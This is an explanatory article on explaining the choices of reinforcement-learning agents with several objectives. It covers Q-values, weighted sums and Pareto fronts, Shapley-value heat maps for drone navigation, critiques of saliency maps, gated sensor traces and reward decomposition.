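# Explaining the choices of reinforcement-learning agents with competing objectives, in text and pictures

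## Agents with several objectives, and what it means to ask why they acted

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Researchers have applied it to many areas, including games, robots and power grids, and most practical tasks involve more than one aim. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, give the example of a reservoir, where storing water through the winter supplies farms in the growing season but also raises the risk of a flood. An agent that controls the dam gates has to give up some of one aim to get more of the other, and someone will eventually ask why it opened the gates on a particular day. Its policy is usually a neural network, and nobody can find the answer by reading the network's parameters.

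Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to explain agents' choices through text or pictures that people can read. They have mostly studied agents with a single objective. Rosero, in *Explainable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, calls the overlap between this field and multi-objective reinforcement learning "largely underexplored".

### States, rewards and Q-values

Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process. The state is a list of features describing the situation at one moment. For a drone, these might be its position, speed, depth-camera readings and battery level. An action is something the agent can do in that state. After each action, the environment moves to a new state, partly by chance, and returns a reward, which is a number that scores what just happened. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action from what it observes.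 A policy may always pick the same action in a given state, or it may give each action a probability.

The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over time, which can mean accepting a poor reward now. To add up rewards that arrive at different moments, the standard formulation multiplies each one by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that comes three steps after the first one counts as 10 × 0.9³, or about 7.3. A low γ makes for a short-sighted agent. The discounted sum is the return, and the return that an agent can expect from a given state after a given first action is the Q-value. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, define it in essentially this way:

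$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,r_{t+1}+\gamma\, r_{t+2}+\gamma^{2} r_{t+3}+\cdots \;\middle|\; s_t=s,\; a_t=a\right]$$

Here s is the current state, a the action being considered, π the policy, r the reward at each later step, and 𝔼 the average over all possible random outcomes. The agent takes action a now, whether or not π would have picked it, and then follows π. A Q-value is therefore a forecast of reward, and the reason for an action can be a reward expected many steps later.

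Not every agent uses such forecasts when it acts. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) divides the main algorithms into value-based and policy-based methods. A value-based agent estimates Q(s, a) for every action and takes the action with the highest value. A policy-based agent adjusts its policy directly from reward feedback, and the trained network can map a state straight to an action. Q-values therefore determine a value-based agent's choice, but for a policy-based agent they estimate how the choice will turn out, and citing them as the reason for it requires further argument.

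### Several objectives, one number

With several objectives, the reward, the return and the Q-value each become a list with one number per objective. Two such lists can't always be ranked, because one policy may be expected to make more progress and another to have fewer collisions. A scalarization function turns each list into a single number (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014, *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*). The usual choice is a weighted sum, w₁Q₁ + w₂Q₂ + …, in which the priority weights w are positive and add up to 1.

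The weighted sum is popular in large part because weighting the total rewards gives the same result as weighting each step's rewards and then adding them up. An engineer can therefore build the weights into the reward and use any ordinary single-objective algorithm. Other scalarizations lack this property. Suppose a user cares mostly about whichever objective falls furthest short of its target. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, there are two objectives, each with a target of 3, and two successive rewards of (0, 3) and (3, 0). Together, the rewards meet both targets exactly and score 0, the best possible score. Scored separately, each misses one target and the two scores add up to −3.03, so an algorithm that learned from the step-by-step scores would optimize the wrong quantity.

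The drawbacks of the weighted sum are more practical. According to Hayes and colleagues, engineers tend to guess at rewards and penalties, train the agent, watch it, and adjust the numbers until its behaviour looks acceptable. Results do not always change in proportion to the weights, so doubling the reward for power output may not double the output. The engineer who chooses the numbers also in effect decides how much flood risk a district should bear, a decision that probably belongs to the government.

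Some policies can be compared without weights. If one policy does at least as well as another on every objective, and better on at least one, then anybody who wants more of each objective should prefer it. A policy is Pareto-optimal when no other policy beats it in this way, so any policy that does better on one objective does worse on another. The set of all Pareto-optimal policies is the Pareto front. Any policy that comes out best under a weighted sum with positive weights is Pareto-optimal, but some Pareto-optimal policies don't come out best under any weights. Roijers and colleagues illustrate this with a mining company. In a version with invented numbers, one site yields 10 units of copper, another yields 10 of zinc, and a mixed site yields 4 of each. If the weights sum to 1, the better of the two single-metal sites always scores at least 5, while the mixed site scores 4. No weighted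 sum will select the mixed site, although an owner with customers for both metals may well want it.

Researchers build agents for such problems in two ways. They can fix the weights and train one policy on the weighted sum, or they can train a set of policies for different weights and choose among them later. Two papers on explaining these agents, *TREX* (2026) and *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (2026), still classify methods this way. Training a set takes more computation, but it is worthwhile when the weights keep changing or when nobody can state them. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a transport authority that wants short journeys and low pollution, and buys pollution credits whose price changes daily. If it already has a policy for every price, it only has to look up the one for today's price. Their other example is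 a new rail line that would spoil a view. Few people can put a number on the view in advance, but many more can choose between actual plans. Some newer methods train a single network that takes the preferences as an extra input, so one set of parameters covers many trade-offs.

The choice of method affects what needs explaining. Rosero thinks weighted sums are simple but often obscure the trade-offs, while sets of policies add another choice to explain, which policy to use. With a set, the explanation for an action may be that someone chose the cautious policy.

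### A drone at a gap

Take a delivery drone (an invented one) that has come to a row of buildings. It can fly through a narrow gap or take a detour around the end. Its designers reward it for progress towards the customer and penalise it for collisions, for energy use and for loss of radio signal. For each action, the drone's expected discounted rewards, already multiplied by the priority weights, are these:

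| Objective | Gap | Detour | Detour minus gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 10 | 7 | −3 |
| Collision | −6 | −1 | +5 |
| Energy | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Signal | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Total (Q-value) | 2 | 4 | +2 |

The drone takes the detour because the detour has the higher Q-value, by 2. Somebody who sees only the totals cannot tell whether the objectives conflicted. In the table above they did, since the detour gains 6 points and loses 4 relative to the gap. Rewards of 5, −1, −1, −1 for the gap and 6, −1, −1, 0 for the detour would give the same totals, 2 and 4, but the detour would then be at least as good on every objective.

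Hayes and colleagues make the same complaint about a household robot that has smashed a vase. Ask what would have happened if it had swerved, and an agent with a single value for everything can report only a drop of 3.451. An agent with separate objectives could report that swerving would have saved the vase and raised the chance of running into the dog by 0.5%. A person can then disagree in two quite different ways: the robot may have overestimated the danger to the dog, or it may have estimated the danger correctly and given it too much importance. (The drone's table does not get all the way there. Its −6 could be a grave danger with a modest weight or a slight danger with a huge one, and to tell which, one needs the weights as well.)

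### Four questions in one word

Gyevnar and Towers (2025) point out in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that the question "Why did you take action A?" can be read in several ways. Four of these readings matter for an agent like the drone, and a good answer to one may not answer another.

An engineer may want to know which inputs mattered, such as whether the depth camera or the battery gauge led the drone to take the detour. Feature attribution gives each input a score for how much it contributed, relative to a reference input. Beechey and colleagues illustrate this with cars that follow road signs. One car reads only the direction on a sign, while another reads both direction and distance and would turn right on either clue alone. Both turn right at the first junction, but the direction gets all the credit in the first car and half the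 credit in the second. Beechey and colleagues also warn that an input can affect the action without affecting the result. Left and right at this junction lead to the destination by routes of equal length, so the sign explains the turn but not the distance travelled. They found that it was often unclear whether earlier methods were explaining the action or the result.

Someone else may want to know what the agent expected on each objective. For the drone, the answer is in the detour column of the table. Those values come from reward decomposition, which splits a Q-value into one part for each objective. Attribution scores do not provide this information, because the depth camera could score high whether the drone is avoiding walls or looking for shortcuts.

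To find out what the drone gave up, one has to compare its choice with an alternative. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed over 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences and concluded that people almost always ask why an event happened instead of some other event, the "foil". A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this action and not that one?" For example, it might say that the drone chose the detour over the gap because the detour improves the collision score by 5, although it reduces progress by 3. Miller's review suggests that this explanation should leave out energy and signal, since people expect one or two selected causes and seldom the full list. The answer depends on the foil, and "Why didn't it turn back?" would require figures that are not in the table.

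The remaining question is what would have changed the choice. People often confuse this with the contrastive question, according to *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024). A contrastive explanation compares two outcomes, whereas a counterfactual explanation looks for a small change in the input that would alter the outcome, such as a gap one metre wider. With several objectives, the priorities can change too. If the drone's collision weight is multiplied by k and the other weights stay the same, the gap scores 8 − 6k and the detour 5 − k, so the drone takes the gap when k is below 0.6. This threshold applies only to this decision and assumes that the forecasts stay the same. A drone retrained under the new weights would also fly differently after this choice, and its forecasts would change.

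All four questions are asked here about a single decision, so their answers are local explanations. A global explanation describes the policy's behaviour as a whole, for instance the gap widths at which the drone generally turns away. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counts 176 works that explain whole policies, 90 that explain single actions and only 13 that explain a sequence of actions. Explanations also differ in timing. A post-hoc explanation is computed after training, without changing the agent. The alternative is to build an agent that people can read, such as a short decision tree. Rosero puts reward decomposition in this second category.

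### True of the agent, and of use to a person

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation states what drove the agent's choice. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper on language-processing models, distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, because an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses some of it. They are also wary of models that supposedly explain themselves, and want researchers to test that claim. Researchers have no record of the agent's true reasons to check against, so they use proxies, such as a fidelity score, which might measure how often an explanation predicts the agent's action. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions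 and can capture different things.

An explanation is useful to the extent that it helps a person predict, judge, correct or choose between agents. Gyevnar and Towers call much the same idea "actionability". They want researchers to measure it by what people can do with an explanation, because ratings of confidence or understanding record only opinions. Anyone who calls an explanation useful also has to specify what it is useful for.

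An explanation can be faithful and still useless. "Detour 4, gap 2" is as faithful as a short statement can be about a drone that takes the highest Q-value, because those two numbers decided the matter. An operator who is wondering whether the collision weight is too high can do nothing with it. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, measured something close to this. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different goals, one of which was to lose a life as fast as possible, and asked 100 people to work out an agent's goal from an explanation. One of the explanations was a sentence describing the agent's next action. With that sentence in front of them people named the right goal 28.7% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. (Had the task been to predict the next action, the same sentence would have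 given the answer away.)

The opposite case sounds less likely, and Jacovi and Goldberg had to invent an example. In it, a system shows users a heat map of the words that supposedly mattered to a model's answer, but it highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users trust the answers that come with sensible-looking maps, distrust the others, and make better decisions as a result, even though none of the maps reflects how the model reached its answer.

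Fluent text carries a milder version of this risk. For *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) recorded people thinking aloud while playing the arcade game Frogger, and trained a network on the transcripts to produce similar remarks about an agent's moves. For a step to the right, it might mention cars to the left and in front. The paper states that such rationales "do not necessarily reveal the true decision making process". Participants rated the remarks on qualities including how understandable and human-like they were, which is evidence that the remarks are plausible but doesn't show whether they are useful. A drone with a similar generator could well produce "I took the detour to stay safe", as a sensible pilot would say. The explanation would sound just as convincing if the drone had taken the detour only for the sake of its radio signal.

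## Two drones explained through their sensor inputs

Two teams have each tried to show which inputs mattered to the choices of a drone whose reward balances progress against safety. He, Aouf and Song computed attribution scores for a network after training it. Sun and colleagues built a network with an adjustable gate for each group of sensors and recorded the gate settings in flight.

### A quadrotor that flies from a depth image

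He, Aouf and Song (2020), in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation*, trained a four-rotor drone to reach a goal across a simulated field of stones. Ten times a second, its policy network receives a depth image and six numbers. Each pixel in the image records the distance to whatever is in front of the camera. The numbers are the horizontal and vertical distances to the goal, the angle between the drone's heading and the goal, the forward and vertical speeds, and the turning rate. The network outputs a forward speed, a climb rate and a turning rate. It has no map and no memory of earlier images, so any explanation of a command must come from the current image and the six numbers.

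Reaching the goal earns a reward of 10. At every other step the reward is progress minus a penalty:

$$r_t = \big[d_{t-1}-d_t\big]-P_t$$

Here d is the distance to the goal in metres, and P combines weighted penalties for closeness to obstacles, for the action and for position error. The text calls all three terms penalties, but the printed formula has minus signs before the last two, which would make them bonuses unless the terms are negative. The obstacle penalty starts 5 metres from a stone and grows as (5 − distance)/4, reaching 0.5 at 3 metres and 1 at 1 metre, where the team counts the flight as a crash and ends it. A drone that flies 0.3 metres closer to the goal therefore gains 0.3, but loses half the obstacle weight if this brings it to 3 metres from a stone.

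He and colleagues add the objectives together before training, so the finished policy has no separate numbers for progress and safety. They explain the policy's commands instead.

### Shapley values

Their scores come from a method that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Suppose a drone commands a speed of 4 metres per second when the way is clear and it is facing the goal. With an obstacle ahead and no angle error, it commands 2. With an angle error and no obstacle, it commands 3. With both, it commands 1.5. (These numbers are invented.) The speed has dropped by 2.5, and the obstacle's share of the drop depends on which change one makes first:

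| Order | Change due to obstacle | Change due to angle error |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle first | 4 → 2: −2 | 2 → 1.5: −0.5 |
| Angle error first | 3 → 1.5: −1.5 | 4 → 3: −1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −1.75 | −0.75 |

Shapley's solution is to average over the orders. The obstacle gets −1.75 and the angle error −0.75, and together they account for the whole drop. With n inputs, the score of input i is

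$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

F is the full set of inputs, and S is any subset of F that leaves out i. f(S) is the output when the inputs in S have their present values and the others count as missing. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Shapley proved that this is the only division that meets four fairness conditions. The scores add up to the whole change. Inputs that make the same difference in every combination get the same score, and an input that never makes a difference gets zero. If the output is a sum of parts, an input's score is the sum of its scores for the parts. Beechey and colleagues illustrate the result with a parliament of three parties that hold 49, 49 and 2 seats. Any two parties make a majority, so each party gets a third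 of the credit for a vote that passes, including the one with 2 seats.

An exact calculation needs the network's output for every combination of inputs, and 20 inputs have more than a million combinations. He et al. therefore use an approximation called DeepSHAP. It replaces the nonlinear steps inside the network with linear ones, defined relative to a reference input, and assigns credit to the inputs by working backwards through the layers once. This is fast enough to run in flight.

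Gradients would have taken even less computation, but a gradient measures only the effect of a tiny change. If a stone is so close that the speed command has already fallen to its minimum, moving the stone by a centimetre doesn't change the command. The gradient is therefore zero, and a gradient method would attribute none of the drone's stop to the stone that caused it.

### From scores to a heat map and a phrase

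The depth image has far too many pixels to score one at a time, and single pixels would mean little to a reader anyway. He and colleagues score visual patterns instead. The network's image layers produce a set of activation maps, small grids that record where in the image each learned pattern occurs. The network averages each grid into one number and passes these averages, along with the six state values, to the layers that compute the commands. DeepSHAP gives a score to every average and every state value. To draw the heat map, the team multiplies each activation map by its pattern's score and adds up the results:

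$$H=\phi_1A_1+\phi_2A_2+\cdots$$

Each of the three commands has its own heat map. He and colleagues call their method SHAP-CAM after Grad-CAM, an older and widely used method that builds its maps in the same way but takes the weights from gradients.

A bright patch on the map may not mark what changed the command. The score measures how far a pattern's average has moved from its value in the reference image, but the map shows the pattern everywhere it occurs now, including places where it also occurred in the reference image. If a pattern responds to both stones and ground, the ground can light up even when only the stone has changed the command.

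For the text, the team compares each command with the one the network gives for the reference input. If the two are close, the phrase is "maintain". Otherwise it is "slow down" or "speed up", and likewise for climbing and turning. The combined phrases read like "slow down, maintain the altitude and turn right". In the journal version, *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV autonomous path planning* (2021), the explanation then gives the two inputs with the highest scores as the reasons. The wording comes from fixed templates, whereas some later systems use a language model to turn the scores into text.

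### Compared with what?

For their reference, He and colleagues chose a drone that has just taken off. It is stationary, 70 metres from the goal, level with it and facing it, with no obstacle in view. Given this input, the trained network commands 3.71 metres per second forwards, almost no climb, and a turn of 4.15 degrees per second to the right. Every score and phrase describes a departure from those commands. "Slow down" therefore means "fly slower than 3.71 metres per second", whatever the drone's current speed. In the team's example flight, the explanation at the first step includes "slow down", although a drone that has just taken off can have had little speed to lose. Similarly, a command to fly straight counts as a departure to the left, because the reference command includes a slight right turn.

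The choice of reference also affects which input gets the credit. If the reference in the invented example above is instead a drone that already has an obstacle ahead and commands 2 metres per second, the same network's output is still 1.5. But the obstacle now gets zero because it no longer differs from the reference, and the angle error gets the entire −0.5. Both explanations are correct because they answer different questions, but an operator would blame the obstacle after reading the first and the heading after reading the second.

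Other researchers average over many inputs instead of using a single reference. *Explainable AI for UAV Mobility Management* (2025) does this for a drone that decides when to switch between mobile-network cells, using background data sampled from the simulator. With an average, it is hard to decide which values to fill in for the missing inputs. Beechey and colleagues illustrate this with their car that follows road signs. The car meets two signs on its route, "right, 10 miles" and "left, 2 miles", and turns the way the arrow points. If missing values are filled in independently, the network has to respond to a sign reading "left, 10 miles", which the car never meets. If only values that occur together on the route are used, the distance gets half the credit for a turn that the car bases on the arrow alone, because each distance always appears with the same direction. Beechey and colleagues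 prefer the second approach, but insist that users know which one was used.

### One flight and 2,858 steps

The team published explanations for three moments of the example flight:

| Step | Phrase | Inputs with most of the credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | slow down, keep altitude, turn right | angle to the goal |
| 53 | slow down, climb, turn right | image patterns |
| 89 | slow down, climb, turn left | image patterns |

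At step 0 the drone was not facing the goal. By step 53 it was close to a stone, and the heat map was bright along the stone's edge. The team then looked at the separate activation maps to interpret the patterns. The pattern credited most for slowing the drone covered the stone's left and right edges. The pattern credited for the climb covered the stone and some ground, and one of the patterns credited for the right turn covered the stone's right edge and the open space behind it.

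For a global explanation, He and colleagues collected the scores from 2,858 steps across 20 flights. Image patterns had the most influence on forward speed, followed by the current speed and the distance to the goal. The angle to the goal had the most influence on turning. Plots of each input's score against its value showed that the further the goal lay to one side, the more strongly the angle favoured turning that way. When the drone was already turning, its current turning speed favoured a turn in the opposite direction. A sensible controller would do the same, since it has to stop turning before it overshoots.

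Beechey and colleagues prove that if the baseline is the agent's own average behaviour, each input's scores cancel to exactly zero over the states the agent visits, however influential the input is. Their proof does not cover a fixed reference like the one He and colleagues use, but anyone who builds a global summary by averaging scores measured against the agent's average behaviour has to discard the signs first.

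In the 2020 paper, the drone reached its goal in about 75% of test flights. He et al. write that the model is "not perfect enough" and that some of the explanations make no sense, which they expect to fix by improving the model. That may work, but a senseless explanation has at least two possible causes. The network may have responded to something irrelevant, or the approximation, the reference or the reading of a heat map may be at fault. These causes are hard to tell apart when the drone fails about one flight in four. He et al. also call attribution "still pretty shallow" because it doesn't explain how the network combines its inputs.

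The 2021 version reports better flying. After retraining at a fixed height and a top speed of 1 metre per second, the drone completed 46 of 50 simulated flights and 4 of 5 real ones around a large tree. The real flights also produced the most informative explanations. Ten seconds into one of them, the drone turned left at 23.3 degrees per second, and most of the credit went to image patterns at the tree's edge. Two seconds later the tree had left the camera's view and the drone turned right, with the credit going to the angle to the goal. The drone has no memory, so it begins to turn back towards the goal as soon as it can no longer see the tree. He and colleagues give this as one reason for its jerky steering. Both papers recommend the explanations for non-experts, but neither tests them on users.

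Researchers still use this general approach. *Understanding visual attention beehind bee-inspired UAV navigation* (2025) reports that earlier studies used SHAP scores and Grad-CAM to analyse learned drone navigation. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) applies SHAP to a controller for industrial compressed air and presents the scores as averages over many inputs, plots against input value, and charts of single decisions.

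### Checking a heat map by changing the scene

The heat map shows which region went with the high scores. He and colleagues' statement that the network detected the edge of the stone is an interpretation of that map. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) studied how often researchers interpret maps this way and whether their interpretations are justified. They searched 90 papers on reinforcement learning and found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps, which are heat maps of the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. In 40 of the 46, researchers used the map to explain the agent's behaviour. Only 3 came with any further experiment.

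Atrey and colleagues then ran such experiments on an agent trained to play two Atari games. They used versions of the games in which they could move objects at will, and made saliency maps in three ways: from gradients, by blurring parts of the image, and by masking objects.

In Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The map often lights up around a "tunnel" through the bricks, and many people explain this by saying that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright patch should follow the tunnel when the bricks move. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways and also mirrored the whole scene. The brightness changed with the tunnel's position on the screen, so the tunnel alone could not have caused it.

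The other game, Amidar, resembles Pac-Man. On the maps, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues froze the displayed score, ran it backwards, reset it now and then, or replaced it with random numbers. The agent collected less reward, usually because it died early, yet the score stayed about as bright as before. The map correctly showed that the score influenced the agent, but not how, or when the influence had become harmful. The researchers also tested their impression from the maps that enemies grow brighter as they approach. They moved the enemies closer or further away and found practically no correlation between distance and brightness.

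They concluded that saliency maps are good for suggesting hypotheses but poor at confirming them. Their experiments covered two games and one kind of agent, and SHAP-CAM did not yet exist, so the experiments do not show that He and colleagues' heat maps mislead. They do suggest a test, which is to mirror the scene at step 53, including the goal. If the drone turned right because of the stone's right edge and the open space behind it, the bright patch should move to the other edge and the drone should turn left. Comparing the stones at steps 53 and 89 hints at this, but the two scenes differ in many other ways.

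### A gate for each group of sensors

Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable group gated priority traces for scalarized multi-objective reinforcement learning*, built the explanation into the network. Their drone flies through a simulated part of Manhattan with shifting winds. At each step it receives 16 numbers, which they sort into seven groups:

| Group | Numbers | Content |
|---|---|---|
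| Goal | 3 | position of the target relative to the drone |
| Kinematics | 3 | the drone's velocity |
| Wind | 3 | wind force |
| Position | 3 | location on the map |
| Signal | 1 | whether the drone has radio coverage |
| Penalty | 2 | the priority weights for this flight |
| Distance | 1 | distance to the nearest obstacle |

A small network encodes each group as a longer list of 64 or 128 numbers. Another small network, the gating network, takes all seven encodings and the 16 raw inputs and produces seven gates between 0 and 1. The drone's network multiplies each group's encoding by its gate, so a gate near 0 almost removes the encoding and a gate near 1 leaves it almost unchanged. The gates do not have to add up to 1, so several can be high at once, for instance wind and distance during a gust near a wall. After further processing, which includes a memory of earlier steps, the network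 picks a movement along each of three axes. Sun and colleagues log the seven gates at every step and call these logs priority traces.

The drone earns points for getting closer to the target, 10 for reaching it and another 10 for avoiding a strong-wind zone. It loses 10 for a collision and smaller amounts for time spent in strong wind. It also loses 0.01 × ω₀ at every step as a time penalty and 0.01 × ω₁ for each step without radio coverage. Each training flight starts with a random ω₀ between 0 and 1, and ω₁ is 1 − ω₀. The drone receives both weights as inputs.

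These priorities affect only the time and signal penalties. They leave the collision, wind and progress terms unchanged, so no setting increases the penalty for hitting a building. Their effect on time and signal is also modest. The two penalties total 0.01 per step without coverage, regardless of the weights, and 0.01 × ω₀ with it. The weights therefore change only the benefit of having coverage, which is 0.01 × ω₁ per step.

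The gates slowed training but did not harm flight performance. Sun and colleagues trained one network without gates, one with gates that had to add up to 1, and one with unconstrained gates. All three ended with about the same reward. The success rate settled above 95% after about 7,000 flights without gates, 9,000 with constrained gates and 12,000 with unconstrained ones.

The traces were nearly flat. Seven equal gates would each have 14.3% of the total, and the actual shares ranged from 12.45% to 15.44%. The goal gate was usually the highest and the kinematics gate the lowest. Many of the gates also rose and fell together. Those for wind and obstacle distance had a rank correlation of 0.947, so an operator who saw both rise could not easily tell whether a gust or a wall was the cause.

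To test whether the gates respond to sensor readings, the team compared each gate with the readings of its own group over ten flights. At matching moments, the wind gate did not correlate with the wind (0.002), and the distance gate correlated weakly with obstacle distance (0.171, not statistically significant). The team also used dynamic time warping, which stretches and squeezes two curves in time to align them as closely as possible, then measures the remaining mismatch. When they replaced the readings with changes over one second, the mismatch fell by about 39% for wind and 19% for obstacle distance. They conclude that the gates respond more to the onset of a gust or a sudden approach than to steady wind or distance.

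This is plausible but preliminary. The team tried changes for these two groups because the first comparison had shown no significant correlation, so the pattern needs to be confirmed on new flights. The 39% drop means that one match is closer than another, but it doesn't show how closely two unrelated curves would match after the same stretching.

### Does a gate explain an action?

Unlike a Shapley score, a gate is part of the network. The drone's network multiplies the wind encoding by the wind gate when computing an action, so the trace is an exact record of part of that computation, but it is uncertain what the gate's value means.

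The main difficulty is that the network has a second route that bypasses the gates. The 16 raw inputs also pass through their own layer and join the gated encodings before the layers that pick the action. Sun and colleagues added this path to preserve the original measurements. Because of it, the wind readings would still reach the controller even if the wind gate were completely closed.

A toy example shows that a gate's value can be a poor measure of a sensor's influence. Suppose a wind reading w changes a command by g × 2w through the gate plus b × w along the raw path. With a gate of g = 0.5 and b = −1, the two effects cancel and the wind has no influence, though the gate is half open. With g = 0.1 and b = 3, the gate is almost shut, but the wind's effect is 3.2w. The real network is far more complicated and may not behave this way, but its design does not rule it out. Removing the raw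 path would not make the gate a reliable measure either, because a low gate on a large encoding can have the same effect as a high gate on a small one, and later layers can ignore what a gate lets through.

The comparisons with sensor readings don't explain the drone's actions either. They test whether the wind gate follows the wind, but explaining an action requires a link between the gate and the action. One could look for that link by holding a gate shut or removing a sensor group from both routes, and seeing whether the drone flies differently. Sun and colleagues treat the traces as patterns of alignment, "not as a causal explanation of action", and suggest using them for audits and perhaps for spotting faulty sensors. For those purposes, it may be enough that a trace is stable and departs from its usual pattern when something goes wrong, although they have not yet tested the traces on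 faults.

### Inputs are not objectives

Even if every score and gate exactly measured an input's influence, a person reading them would still have to work out which objective the drone had given up, and for what.

For the invented delivery drone at its gap, the Q-value is 2 higher for the detour than for the gap, made up of −3 for progress, +5 for collisions, −1 for energy and +1 for signal. Suppose Shapley values are computed for this difference, relative to a reference input for which the two routes are equal on every objective. Suppose also that the progress and collision forecasts depend only on the depth camera, the energy forecast only on the battery gauge, and the signal forecast only on the radio receiver. Each input's Shapley value for the total difference is the sum of its Shapley values for the four objectives, so the camera gets −3 + 5 = +2, the radio +1 and the battery −1.

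For a second drone, the detour is better by 1 on progress and by 1 on collisions, with energy and signal the same as for the first. Its camera also gets +2, and the other scores are unchanged. The first drone accepted a serious loss of progress to avoid a collision, while the second gave up only a little energy. Their attributions are identical because one sensor can inform several objectives, and its opposing effects cancel in the total.

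The scores for He and colleagues' drone are ambiguous in the same way. At step 53 the drone probably slowed down to avoid the obstacle penalty, as a reader would infer from the credit given to image patterns. But the pattern associated with the right turn covered open space as well as the stone's edge, so the drone may have turned to find a way through as much as to escape the stone, and the scores would look the same in either case.

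Sun and colleagues' sensor groups are easier to mistake for objectives because some of them share a name with one. Wind and signal each have both a gate and a penalty. But the wind readings also help the drone hold its course to the target, so a high wind gate does not necessarily mean that the drone is prioritizing wind avoidance. The actual priority weights are also inputs, in the "penalty" group, but that group's gate scales the encoding of both weights together, so it cannot show which one prevailed. An operator who finds the drone too timid would want to know how much progress it expected to lose and how much collision risk it expected to avoid, but the scores and gates show neither.

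## What the agent expects to gain or lose on each objective

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to show what an agent expects to gain or lose on each objective. Engineers often write a reward as a sum of terms, one for each objective, but an ordinary training algorithm receives only the total. Juozapaitis and colleagues gave the algorithm the separate terms and had it learn a forecast for each. Earlier researchers had split rewards in similar ways, mostly to make agents learn faster.

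### One forecast per objective

Let C be the set of objectives and R_c the reward for objective c, with any priority weight already multiplied in. The total reward is the sum of the R_c. An average of sums equals the sum of the averages, so the Q-value splits in the same way:

$$R(s,a)=\sum_{c\in C}R_c(s,a)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{c\in C}Q^{\pi}_c(s,a)$$

Q_c is the Q-value for objective c alone. For the invented delivery drone, the detour's Q-values are 7 for progress, −1 for collisions, −2 for energy and 0 for signal, which add up to 4. The usual picture is a bar chart with a group of bars for each action and one bar per objective in each group.

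Nobody can recover what an agent expects on each objective from the total alone, because many different combinations add up to the same total. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) proves a related result, that an agent's Q-values alone do not determine which future states it expects to visit. An engineer who wants the separate values therefore has to train a predictor for them, either along with the agent or afterwards.

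### Every bar must describe the same flight

An agent learns a Q-value by comparing its forecast with the reward it just received plus its forecast from the next state. That second forecast depends on the agent's next action, which the algorithm has to assume and can easily get wrong when there are several objectives.

Suppose that the drone, having taken the detour, can either cut the corner at the end of the buildings or swing wide. The forecasts for the whole detour are then:

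| Objective | Cutting the corner | Swinging wide |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 8 | 7 |
| Collision | −4 | −1 |
| Energy | −2 | −2 |
| Signal | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 4 |

The drone will swing wide, so the correct bars for the detour are 7, −1, −2 and 0. If each forecast instead used the next action that is best for its own objective, the progress bar would show 8 (from cutting the corner) and the collision bar would show −1 (from swinging wide). The four bars would then total 5, which no possible flight achieves.

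HRA, a 2017 method for faster learning, makes this mistake. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested it in Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold and treasure, where reaching the treasure ends the game. In the cell directly below the treasure, the HRA agent kept moving to the right, into a wall, until time ran out. The bars showed that it credited this useless move with both the treasure and the gold. Moving up would have collected the treasure but ended the game, ruling out any gold. For the move to the right, the treasure forecast was based on going up next, and the gold forecast on fetching the gold. With a discount factor of 0.99, delaying the treasure by one step reduced its value by only 1%. Since the agent had not moved, the values were the same at the next step, and it made the same choice again.

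The remedy is to find the next action that is best overall and use it for every objective:

$$a^{+}=\arg\max_{a'}\sum_{c\in C}Q_c(s',a')$$

$$Q_c(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a)+\alpha\big[r_c+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a^{+})\big]$$

Here s′ is the next state, r_c is the reward received for objective c, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far each new experience shifts the old forecast. HRA uses the same update but chooses a⁺ separately for each objective. Juozapaitis and colleagues call the corrected version decomposed reward Q-learning, or drQ. They proved that it converges to the best policy and to the correct value for each objective if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and stores a separate number for each combination. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, which must generalise between states.

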